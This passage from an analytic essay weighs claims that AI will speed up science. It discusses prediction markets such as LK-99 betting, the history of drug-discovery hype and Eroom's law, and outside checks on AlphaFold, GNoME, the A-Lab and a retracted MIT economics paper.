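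All of this concerns experiments that someone has already done. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes markets on 22 hypotheses that researchers were testing with new designs, in a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Thirty-nine people traded, and neither the market nor the survey predicted the results well. This is one small study, but its traders were closer to the position of someone judging an acceleration claim, who has no earlier p-value to look up.

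### Markets against polls

Beating the plain average of a survey is a weak test of a prediction market. The most demanding comparison took place in the IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a prediction market or a prediction poll, in which they typed in probabilities and received Brier scores for accuracy. The two groups forecast 261 events over two years.

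The market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But when the researchers combined the forecasts using the Good Judgment Project's full method, the polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which is when a legislator has to act on an acceleration claim.

A defender of markets can reply that these traders competed for a ranking without risking their own money, and that real money might have drawn in better-informed people. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have also beaten real-money markets on US interest rate decisions, where a great deal of money is at stake, but it sells their forecasts. Even so, Hanson's claim that no public method should outdo a market looks too strong, at least for markets of the size that scientific questions attract.

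Metaculus collects forecasts and is not a market, though people often quote its numbers as if they were market prices. Users enter probabilities, the site combines them, and accurate forecasters earn points and sometimes prizes. Because nobody can buy or sell anything, a rich trader can't move the number by betting heavily, but an expert who sees that it is wrong can't profit by betting against it. As in the replication markets, Metaculus users also forecast whether published results will hold up, including those of recent psychology papers as part of *Transparent Replications*.

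Polls of this kind have already covered claims about AI in science. The drug company Roche asked how many drug candidates the AI company Insilico Medicine would announce as having entered the last phase of US trials by 30 September 2025. In Good Judgment Open's *As of 30 September 2025, how many novel drug candidates* (2025), 101 forecasters gave zero a 95% chance, and they were right. Insilico announced the first patient in such a trial a year later, in September 2026. The forecast was useful for planning the next few months, but it showed nothing about whether AI would speed up drug development.

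### Three weeks of LK-99

The clearest case of real-time betting on a surprising scientific claim came in 2023. On 22 July a South Korean group posted papers saying that LK-99, a lead compound containing a little copper, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, and all the known ones need extreme cold or enormous pressure. If the claim had been true, it would have been among the most valuable discoveries of the century.

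It was also easy to bet on, because many laboratories could make the material within days. People bet cryptocurrency on Polymarket and play money on Manifold. Prices on these markets climbed around 1 August, when a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted simulations that seemed encouraging and a video from a Chinese university showed a flake of the material partly levitating. Some prices peaked at around 50%.

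Then one group traced the sudden drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity. Another grew pure crystals and found that they barely conducted electricity. Prices fell to a few per cent, and by 16 August *Nature* had reported that the mystery was solved.

Anyone following the price could see the claim collapse early, without reading a physics paper. The price's earlier rise is harder to defend, because every previous claim of this kind had failed and most specialists were sceptical throughout. A physicist who gave LK-99 a 5% chance could have bought "no" at 50 cents and expected to nearly double the money within weeks. Too few did so to stop the rise. Polymarket did not then accept customers in the United States, and Manifold paid nothing of value, so the people who knew most had little reason to trade. Hanson had imagined a market on cold fusion, an equally famous false alarm of 1989,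 and hoped that prices would ignore publicity, but LK-99 prices seem to have followed it for about a week.

### Thin markets, disputed answers and insiders

Thin trading is the most common complaint about markets on science, and it is the easiest to fix. In the pooled replication markets, each question attracted 76 trades on average, and nine tenths of the improvement in accuracy came within the first 69. A few dozen informed people are enough if someone gives them money to bet with. Hanson concedes that without this money, thin markets stay thin, because traders prefer markets where others already trade. He proposes the subsidised program described above. A hundred markets with b = 10,000 would cost a government at most about $693,000, compared with the $1.2 billion the White House wants for the office behind the Genesis Mission.

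The sponsor also has to settle the bets. Even on Metaculus, where professionals write the questions, about 8% are cancelled (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). Disputes over settlement get worse when money is at stake. In 2025 people traded more than $200 million on Polymarket over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit by the end of June. He appeared in a black jacket that many newspapers called a suit, but the market paid out on "no". Bets on an "AI-discovered drug" or "scientific productivity" would be harder to settle, because those terms are much vaguer than "suit".

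Hanson suggests offering "too vague to judge" as one of the answers, and delaying the verdict until it is obvious. He also suggests using a lottery to pay for careful judging in a small market. Suppose traders have $10 at stake, a judge costs $5, and the rules allow the judge at most 10% of the stakes. The organisers bet the $10 in a fair lottery with a one in five chance of winning $50. If they win, 10% of the $50 covers the judge's full $5 fee. If they lose, every contract is worthless and nobody needs a judge. Traders lose 10% on average.

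Dreber and colleagues make a related proposal that suits AI results better. Organisers could open markets on many claims and test only a random few. For instance, they could take bets on 100 materials that an AI system is said to have discovered, pay an independent laboratory to check ten, and refund the bets on the rest. Traders would have to think about all 100, because they wouldn't know which ten would be checked.

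Insiders are a harder problem. In January 2026 an account on Polymarket made about $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before US forces captured him. Hanson was not worried about insiders in science, because "nature has no insiders or employees". That is true of a particle's mass, but AI companies have employees, some of whom have seen the results of unreleased models. Their bets would make the price more accurate, but would also take money from outsiders, who stop trading if they expect to lose to insiders. An insider may also be able to change the outcome, for example by delaying an announcement past the closing date. The replication projects dealt with insiders by excluding the people running the experiments, and a market on an AI company's promises could exclude its staff or publish their trades.

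Some traders copy the market price. The *Financial Times* tested an AI forecasting system on US interest rate decisions, and Good Judgment reports that it did only as well as the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. If half the traders in a market work like this, their trades add volume but no information, and the price may seem to reflect the judgement of many people when it reflects that of a few. An easy check, drawn from the replication projects, is to collect every trader's private forecast before trading opens. If the price later moves far from the average of those forecasts, a non-expert can ask what the traders learned in between.

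### Bets that take years to pay

Claims that AI will speed up a science often concern 2035 or 2040, and the price of a bet that far ahead can't be read directly as a probability. At 4% interest, $1 that is certain to arrive in 14 years is worth 1/1.04¹⁴, or about 58 cents, today. Even someone sure that an event will happen in 2040 should therefore pay no more than 58 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does.

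The same arithmetic can keep the price of a false claim too high. Suppose a contract says that AI will cure all cancers by 2040, and it sells for 30 cents. A trader who is certain this won't happen can buy "no" for 70 cents and collect $1 in 14 years, a return of about 2.6% a year. A savings account at 4% pays better, so the trader has no reason to bet against the claim unless the price rises above 42 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance has no reason to trade at any price between about 29 and 71 cents. A reader who takes a price in that range as a forecast could be wrong by 20 points in either direction.

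Hanson proposes letting the stakes earn interest while traders wait, or holding them in shares. Kalshi, a large American exchange, already pays interest on open bets. With interest at the market rate, the 58 cents becomes a dollar again. Traders also don't have to wait until 2040, since they can sell when the price moves, just as a 50-year-old can buy a 40-year bond and sell it early. But they then depend on other traders coming to agree with them before they need the money. Hanson admits that correcting a long-term price may earn very little more than an ordinary investment.

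Paying traders interest doesn't help with the boldest claims. Hanson observes that hardly anyone would bet on technology making everybody so wealthy that money stops mattering, because a winner would have no use for the payout. A weaker form of this problem affects any forecast that AI will bring decades of progress in a few years. Suppose traders think this has a 30% chance, and that an extra dollar would be worth half as much to them if it happened. They will pay only about 18 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. The price is then 12 percentage points below their actual estimate, and subsidies or better judges won't fix this.

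A market can link a distant question to a nearer one. For example, traders could buy contracts on the chemistry test from the previous section, with results due in 2028 and stakes that earn interest. A contract that pays $1 if the AI team makes 30 or more compounds might sell for 45 cents. Another, which pays $1 only if the team does so and the number of new solids in commercial use also doubles by 2035, might sell for 18 cents. Dividing 18 by 45 gives the traders' forecast of a doubling if the test succeeds, which is 40%. If a third contract, which pays $1 if the test fails and the number doubles anyway, sells for 5 cents, the forecast of a doubling if the test fails is 5/55, or 9%. A legislator could read both forecasts before the experiment began. Traders could take most of their profit in 2028, when the result moved the prices, instead of waiting until 2035.

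## Does the history of drug discovery predict what AI will do?

Skilled forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and its base rate, how often the outcome occurred in those cases. Drug research seems to offer an obvious reference class, because about once a decade since 1981, people have announced a technology that would transform the search for drugs. The technologies were computers to design drugs, robots to make and test them by the million, and a map of the human genome to show what they should target. People who trust track records tend to think these cases justify a low estimate for AI. Many people who build AI think the cases have little relevance to it.

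A forecaster's initial estimate strongly affects what they should believe after seeing new evidence. Suppose two forecasters see a result that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. The one who first gave the claim a 5% chance should move to about 17%, and the one who gave it a 50% chance should move to 80%.

### Computers that design drugs

In August 1981 the magazine *Discover* reported that drug companies screened about 8,000 compounds for each one that reached the market. It said computers would improve the odds by showing chemists which compounds were not worth making, and could save the industry "millions of dollars and thousands of man-hours". Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who has backed several companies that design drugs by computer, quotes the article in his LifeSciVC post *Four Decades Of Hacking Biotech And Yet Biology Still Consumes Everything* (2017).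 A couple of months after the *Discover* article, *Fortune* put Merck's computer group on its cover under the title "Next Industrial Revolution".

In April 1991, *Forbes* said that "rational drug design", which means designing a molecule to fit the structure of the protein it should act on, might account for half the research money at large drug companies by the end of the decade. O'Connor (1993), in *Rational drug design, medicinal chemistry, planned serendipity and the impact of automation*, used information from colleagues at other companies and from software suppliers to estimate that the share in 1991 was only 5 to 10% of spending on drug discovery. Rational design budgets had been growing by a little over 20% a year and total research budgets by 15%, so the share was growing by about a twentieth each year. A non-expert could have used these figures to calculate that, at that pace, a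 10% share in 1991 would become about 15% by 2000.

O'Connor worked at Bristol-Myers Squibb and had more faith in testing large numbers of compounds. His best evidence was the race to block endothelin, a substance in the body that raises blood pressure, which began after researchers reported its discovery in 1988. Some chemists modified endothelin itself and learned little of use. The rational designers needed the structure of the protein that endothelin acts on, and still did not have it in 1992. Companies that tested everything in their stores found a blocker in a fermentation broth, probably by early 1990.

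But O'Connor was writing just before the method's best result. In 1995 and 1996 US regulators approved saquinavir, ritonavir and indinavir, which block an HIV protein. Their designers relied heavily on that protein's structure, and the drugs helped turn AIDS from a fatal disease into a treatable one. The general savings that *Discover* described did not follow. Booth's counterexample is p38, a protein involved in inflammation. Chemists published dozens of reports of using computers to find molecules that bind to it, but the drugs kept failing in trials.

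### Compounds by the million

By 1990 Merck could test 40,000 samples a year, and O'Connor thought the industry's new problem was running out of things to test. Combinatorial chemistry seemed to solve this problem. In this method, chemists react sets of building blocks with one another in every combination, so three sets of 100 blocks give a million products. Nash wrote in *Start-Ups at Cutting Edge of Science Innovations*, a 1998 article in Harvard's student newspaper, that a single researcher could make a few thousand variants of a molecule in minutes, which might once have taken a chemist years.

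The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who worked in the industry at the time, remembers someone seriously trying to persuade him that all medicinal chemistry would turn into combinatorial chemistry. New companies sold enormous libraries of compounds, but screening them produced very little, and most of the combinatorial chemistry machines ended up in basements. The libraries yielded fewer promising compounds than the collections that drug companies' own chemists had built up over the years. Many samples were impure, and the active molecules were often too large and awkward to make good drugs.

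The idea later came back. Chemists now attach a short piece of DNA to each molecule as a barcode, so they can mix vast numbers of molecules with a protein and read the barcodes to identify the ones that stick. Lowe has seen presentations on libraries with more compounds than the entire registry of known chemicals, and he noticed that he was tempted to believe in the idea again.

### The genome

In a 2001 interview, Mark Levin, chief executive of Millennium Pharmaceuticals, said that within five to ten years he wanted the company to be worth more than $100 billion, have five to ten products on the market, and lead the world in productivity and personalised medicine. Tummino (2024), in *Medicinal Chemistry In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that less than a year later the company, where he then worked, laid off 800 people, about a third of its staff. It had one approved drug, the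 cancer treatment Velcade, which did not come from genomics. Takeda bought the company in 2008 for under $9 billion.

When President Bill Clinton announced the draft human genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases, if not all. Francis Collins, who led the American part of the public genome project, made more precise forecasts. In a 2001 article with the geneticist Victor McKusick, he expected tests that predict a person's risk of as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010, and gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020.

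The first of these forecasts shows why a forecast should define what counts as coming true. Companies were selling genetic tests for disease risk by 2010, so it came true if "available" means on sale. But when researchers tried to predict heart disease with 101 genetic variants in a study that had followed 19,000 women for about 12 years, the variants added nothing useful to the ordinary risk factors. By 2020 scientists had developed some excellent gene-based drugs, including the PCSK9 inhibitors, which lower cholesterol and came from the discovery of families with unusual versions of one gene. But the expected wave of gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness had not arrived.

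### Cheaper tools, costlier drugs

Over the same decades, new drugs became far more expensive to develop. Between 1950 and 2010, research spending per new drug approved in the US rose about a hundredfold after inflation, doubling roughly every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards. Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

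Research tools improved enormously while this was happening. According to *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster, and working out a protein's structure took a thousandth of the labour. Several of these speed-ups in individual steps were larger than any that people now claim for AI in the laboratory.

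Eroom's law describes the number of drugs approved per dollar of R&D spending, not the number approved per year. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 even as approvals per dollar collapsed, as Scannell explains in the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Neither measure accounts for quality. A drug that helps a few hundred patients counts as much as a COVID vaccine, and an approval in 1960 required much weaker evidence than one today.

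### Why testing more compounds did not help

Scannell's explanation centres on predictive validity. Researchers can't try every compound on patients, so they use stand-ins such as cells in a dish, diseased mice or computer models. A stand-in has high predictive validity if it ranks compounds in nearly the same order as trials in patients would. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship between the stand-in's results and those in patients.

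A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Suppose a company tests N compounds and takes the best scorer forward. If test scores and true quality both follow bell curves, then

expected quality of the chosen compound = r · m(N)

Here r is the predictive validity and m(N) is the expected top score among N compounds. Quality and scores are measured in standard deviations above the average compound. The expected top score is about 3.24 for 1,000 compounds, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.38 for 100,000.

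| Predictive validity | 1,000 tested | 10,000 tested | 100,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |

A company that tests 1,000 compounds at a validity of 0.4 gets a quality of 1.30. If it tests a hundred times as many but validity slips to 0.3, quality rises only to 1.32. Scannell and Bosley's full model, in which compounds must pass several stages, gives a similar result: a change of 0.1 in validity can offset a tenfold and sometimes a hundredfold change in the number tested. Many people in the industry would consider a change of 0.1 too small to worry about, or impossible to measure.

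Scannell argues that validity has fallen even as biology has advanced because companies stop using good stand-ins once they have yielded good drugs. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure responded to drugs much as people do, so companies found excellent drugs for both. When the patents expired, those drugs became cheap generics that any new drug has to beat. Generics rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. Companies therefore moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the stand-ins are poor. They have little reason to build better ones, because once a trial shows that a new approach works, competitors can copy it without having paid to develop the stand-in.

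This account is plausible but hard to test, because researchers almost never measure predictive validity directly. Scannell and Bosley present the long decline in validity as a hypothesis. Tougher regulation and competition from generics would raise costs even if every laboratory test were as good as before.

The years since 2010 provide some evidence for Scannell's theory. Approvals have roughly doubled, and the number of new drugs per dollar has stopped falling or risen slightly. Scannell attributes part of this to genetics, which lets researchers pick out patients whose disease has a single known cause and build better stand-ins for that disease. This fits his theory, although he offered the explanation after the event. The gain is also smaller than it looks, because many of the new drugs are for rare diseases and help fewer people. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), analysing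 the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, put the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion and judged the improvements to be transient.

### The hype cycle

People who tell these stories often fit them to the "hype cycle", a curve that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. Expectations for a new technology rise quickly to a peak, collapse into a trough, then climb slowly to a plateau where people use the technology for what it does well. In *The golden age of computational materials science* (Scientific American, 2013), the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar thought that computational drug design had followed this curve and that computational materials design might too.

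Combinatorial chemistry fits the curve well, but computational design has had more than one peak. In *Tantalising technology* (2015), Lowe describes the enthusiasm of Cyrus Levinthal, who displayed a protein's structure on a screen at MIT in 1964. He also describes another surge in the late 1980s, well after the *Fortune* cover. When Lowe joined the industry in 1989, his company had a room labelled "CADD", for computer-assisted drug design, and chemists down the hall had put up a sign calling themselves the "brain-assisted" group. He suspects that the booms and busts are small wiggles on a steadily rising line.

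A more basic problem with using the hype cycle to forecast is that it doesn't specify how long the trough lasts or how high the plateau is, so almost any history can be made to fit. If AI disappoints in 2028, a believer in the cycle can say it is in the trough, and if it does well, that it has reached the plateau. Most technologies also don't seem to follow the curve. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of them go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Someone who says "this is just the trough" is therefore making an optimistic prediction that needs its own evidence.

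In *AI in drug design* (2025), Green, a consultant in the field, expects the curve to look different this time. A recent phone is 5,000 times faster than the best supercomputer of 1985, and a method for calculating how tightly a molecule binds, invented in 1987, has only now become practical. Those are good reasons to expect better tools, but the argument from computing power has a poor record. As Lowe pointed out, drug design problems were still hard after 25 years of faster computers.

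### Which cases to count

The cases so far are mostly disappointments, partly because disappointments make good warnings. Writers looking for a parallel to AI remember Millennium and forget the technologies that worked. Nash's 1998 article compared the new firms with an earlier wave that included Genentech and Amgen. Those earlier firms had used recombinant DNA, which lets cells make human proteins, to produce important drugs for diseases such as hepatitis and cancer. Regulators approved the first of these drugs, human insulin, in 1982, only four years after scientists had got bacteria to make it. Monoclonal antibodies are another technology that worked. Scientists first made them in 1975, and they disappointed people in the 1980s, but they now treat cancers and autoimmune diseases on a huge scale.

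Including the successes changes the base rate, but so does the question the forecaster asks.

| Technology | Routine tool today? | Led to approved drugs? | Did drugs per research dollar rise within 20 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monoclonal antibodies (1975) | Yes | Many | No |
| Recombinant DNA (late 1970s) | Yes | Many | No |
| Computer-aided design (1981) | Yes | Yes, such as the HIV drugs | No |
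| Combinatorial chemistry (about 1990) | Yes, with DNA barcodes | A few, such as the cancer drug sorafenib | No |
| Human genome (2001) | Yes | Yes, such as PCSK9 inhibitors | Slightly, after 2010 |

All five became routine tools, and at most one was followed by a rise in the whole field's productivity. With so few cases, forecasters often add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before calculating the rate. That gives an 86% chance (6 in 7) that AI will become a routine tool of drug research, and a 14% to 29% chance (1 or 2 in 7) that a rise in the field's productivity will follow.

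These numbers are rough. A list of famous technologies leaves out those that failed quietly, so the 86% is probably too high. The last column doesn't show cause, since productivity might have fallen even faster without recombinant DNA. The five cases also overlap in time and share one industry's troubles, so they provide less evidence than five independent cases would. Even so, honest people will give a non-expert different answers to "did it work?" if they have different columns in mind.

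The best defence of the old promises is that the methods did become useful. Tummino, now chief scientist at Nimbus Therapeutics, a company that Booth co-founded, argues that genomics transformed drug discovery, because researchers today could hardly do their jobs without genome sequences. Booth says that nearly every successful project he has joined on conventional, small-molecule drugs used computational design. *What has computer-aided molecular design ever done for drug discovery* (2006) lists norfloxacin, an antibiotic that reached the market in 1984, among the drugs that such methods influenced. This evidence supports the enthusiasts' view that the methods would help, but not their predictions of how soon and how much, which are what a claim of acceleration is about. If 50 years of progress takes 40 years instead of the promised five, the claim was false even though progress did speed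 up.

Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In 2013 Jogalekar listed questions that computational chemists had not answered after 30 years, including how to predict the folded structure of a protein. Seven years later AlphaFold largely answered that question for single proteins. A forecast based on the record of earlier attempts would have missed this because a condition for success had changed. Green notes that researchers had by then built a public collection of protein structures, which now holds more than 200,000 and would cost about $20 billion to replace. There is no collection of comparable quality on how drugs affect patients. A non-expert can ask whether a condition for success has also changed in the field a new claim is about.

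Amodei and others could object to comparing AI with earlier technologies, because they expect AI to do nearly everything a biologist does, and no earlier technology came close to that. Such AI would be like adding many more researchers, and the drug industry has already tried something like that. Drugs approved per dollar fell a hundredfold while yearly approvals held steady, so real spending must have risen about a hundredfold. Much of that money went to failed trials rather than to thinking, and better thinking might have avoided some of the failures. Still, this history suggests that adding research effort isn't enough if researchers can't tell which compounds will work.

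### Is the same thing happening now?

Past cases are a more convincing guide to the future if whatever caused them still operates. In drug research, speeding up one step has repeatedly left a slower one as the bottleneck. The drug designer Hugo Kubinyi traced the sequence in a set of slides. The bottleneck was first making compounds, then, until about 2000, finding out whether they were absorbed properly and safe. After that, it was knowing whether a protein was worth targeting. Booth says that a 28-day toxicity study takes months from start to final report, however much a company pays.

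The best current evidence on whether AI repeats the pattern comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, equivalent to about 16% more work for someone who works 45 hours. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to 41%, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

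Checking AI's results also uses up some of the time it saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking the results, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The share is highest in health and the life sciences. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that fields which can test ideas entirely by computer should speed up more than physical fields, where checking a prediction often means doing the experiment. The history of drug discovery is therefore a better guide to what AI will do in biology and much of chemistry than in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

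The scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and they estimated their own time savings. Many of the researchers work for a company that sells AI, so their finding about bottlenecks, which doesn't help sell it, is easier to trust than the seven-hour figure. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) gives similar evidence from OpenAI about where AI helps. It studied 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them complete research tasks faster. They were probably right about the tasks, as the combinatorial chemists were, but completing tasks faster doesn't necessarily speed up discovery.

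A longer backlog does not settle the argument, though, because Codreanu and colleagues did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were. In the simplified model above, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10,000 at a validity of 0.4 raises the quality of the best pick from 1.30 to 1.54. Raising validity to 0.5 with only 1,000 candidates increases it to 1.62. So an AI system that helps scientists choose what to test could be more useful than one that gives them ten times as many ideas. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can do this by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Tummino reports that combining computational and medicinal chemists at Nimbus has improved the quality of drug candidates and the range of proteins they can target more than it has improved speed.

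A laboratory could check whether AI chooses hypotheses well before any drug is developed. It could have the system rank the backlog of untested hypotheses, then test the top 20 and 20 picked at random, without telling the people running the experiments which are which. If the top 20 succeed no more often than the others, the system is only adding hypotheses to the backlog without helping the laboratory choose among them.

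## Do headline AI results in biology and chemistry hold up?

Outsiders have checked several of the best-known AI results in biology and chemistry. Some held up well, while others turned out to be smaller than claimed or failed entirely. Non-experts can therefore look back at each announcement for clues that someone without a chemistry degree could have noticed at the time.

### AlphaFold and the blind test

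Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 1994 a group of biologists started CASP, a contest held every two years, to test how well people could predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Entrants see only the order of the amino acids and send in their predictions, which independent assessors compare with the measured shapes.

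The main score is the global distance test (GDT). The assessors lay the prediction over the measured shape and count the percentage of amino acids that sit within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 89.5. The organisers treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest class of proteins, the best team's median score was roughly 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind entered the first version of AlphaFold. In November 2020 the second version scored 87 on that class and 92.4 across all the proteins.

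The jump was so large that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, therefore gave the teams a protein whose shape his own group had failed to work out in ten years, so no one could look up the answer. Using AlphaFold's prediction, his group solved it in about half an hour.

A legislator who knew no biology could have followed all this. The contest had run for 26 years, so there were earlier scores to compare against, and the people who held the answers had no stake in DeepMind. The check also came before the announcement. DeepMind has since released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry.

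The effect on drug discovery is harder to see. In 2024 a team led by Brian Shoichet and Bryan Roth used computers to search huge libraries for compounds that would bind to two receptors, once using AlphaFold's predicted shapes of the receptors and once using measured ones. They then made and tested the best candidates. The predicted shapes led to working molecules about as often as the measured ones did. This is good evidence that AlphaFold can replace a laboratory measurement at this step, but finding a molecule that binds comes early in a drug project. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug design. In January 2025 he hoped to have its drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, and a year later he was aiming for the end of 2026. A one-year delay is not unusual in this industry, but the drugs still have to get through clinical trials, where most drugs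 fail.

### Two million crystals

On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers about AI and new materials. In one, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME program had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, and that about 380,000 of them were stable, meaning that by its calculations they would not break down into other compounds. The company said this increased the number of stable materials known to humanity tenfold. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reported that GNoME, trained on crystals of up to four elements, had found crystals of five and six, and quoted an outside chemist, Keith Butler, on why it matters when a model goes beyond its training data.

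Four months later, two materials chemists picked ten of the 384,870 stable entries at random and found a known structure to match each one (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*).

GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, where atoms settle into ordered patterns. But terbium and samarium, for example, are so alike that in a real crystal they mix at random over the same positions. GNoME gave each metal its own positions, so a known mixture looked like a new structure. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 18,138 entries containing radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities, such as actinium, and another 23,529 containing technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up 11% of the database, and anyone could have found them by looking up the radioactive elements in a periodic table and searching for them.

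Ten entries are a small sample, though. If a quarter of the database were truly new, a random ten would still include no new structures about 6% of the time, so the check can't rule out tens of thousands of real discoveries. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the database to contain some real discoveries and judged the underlying approach sound. DeepMind had also reported that outside laboratories independently made 736 of the structures.

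Other people's summaries of the critique were harsher than the critique itself. In Normal Tech's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a sample of 250 compounds was "mostly junk". The chemists had skimmed the first 250 entries of a smaller archive to look for problems, and did not estimate how many were bad. Non-experts should check a debunking against its source as carefully as they would check the original claim.

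The clearest warning sign in the announcement was probably its claim that DeepMind had "discovered" 2.2 million materials, almost none of which had been made. A reader could have asked how many of them existed.

### What "new" meant at the A-Lab

The other *Nature* paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), seemed to answer that question. It described the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley. Software proposes a recipe that resembles published ones, robots mix and heat the powders, and an X-ray machine records a pattern that depends on how the atoms in the product are arranged. Other software uses the pattern to estimate how much of the product is the target compound, and if it is less than half, the system tries another recipe. In 17 days the A-Lab ran 355 experiments and, according to the team, made 41 of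 its 58 targets, which they called novel compounds.

Soon after publication Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, wrote on X that the analysis had very serious problems. Leslie Schoop of Princeton saw this and offered to work with him, according to Chemistry World. Their team's paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined the products one by one and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms mix at random, mistaken for new ones. Cheetham and Seshadri found the same error in GNoME. The A-Lab's software had checked whether the X-ray pattern fitted the target. It should also have checked whether a known material, or a mixture of several, would fit as well.

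Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 that a human could certainly analyse the samples better, but the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in January 2026, 26 months after the paper. They reported that they had reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with four inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the platform and not necessarily new to science, and the title no longer includes the word "novel".

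A careful reader could have found this definition on the first page of the original paper, which described the targets as "new to the lab". But the same sentence added that, as far as the team knew, 52 of the 58 had no earlier synthesis reports. Most readers would take that to mean the materials were new to science, not just to the lab, so they can hardly be blamed for misunderstanding.

Experts still disagree about what the A-Lab made. Leeman and colleagues thought the team had misidentified the vast majority of the products, while the correction, which reviewers checked, upholds 36 of the identifications. X-ray patterns alone can't always settle the question, since two materials can have nearly identical patterns. The lab's speed is less controversial. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported in mid-2026 that the A-Lab works through experiments about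 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Making and measuring samples got much faster, but the mistakes came in identifying the samples, which still needed skilled people.

### The study that economists admired

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper on whether AI speeds up research. He described a randomised trial in which an American company gave an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials researchers. He reported that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more product prototypes. The gains shrank at each later stage, as one would expect if the later stages had bottlenecks, and this made the paper more believable.

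According to BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu called the work "fantastic", and his colleague David Autor said he was "floored". *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report among its documents on the case, so the paper had probably reached the people who brief Congress.

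On 16 May 2025 MIT disowned the paper. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), a disciplinary committee stated that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. Acemoglu and Autor, who had taken their concerns to the university, said the same. MIT has not published its review's findings, citing student privacy law. The blogger behind BS Detector, who trained in materials science, went further and argued that someone had probably invented the data.

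The blogger also listed warning signs, some of which a non-expert could have spotted. Hardly any American company employs 1,000 people to discover materials in fields as different as metal alloys and biomaterials. A company that had run such an expensive experiment would be unlikely to give the results to one early-stage doctoral student. And almost every result was large, clean and in the expected direction, which rarely happens in studies of real workplaces. Other signs took specialist knowledge to spot. For example, Toner-Rodgers used a single measure of similarity for all kinds of material, which a materials scientist would have found bizarre, but most of the paper's early readers were economists.

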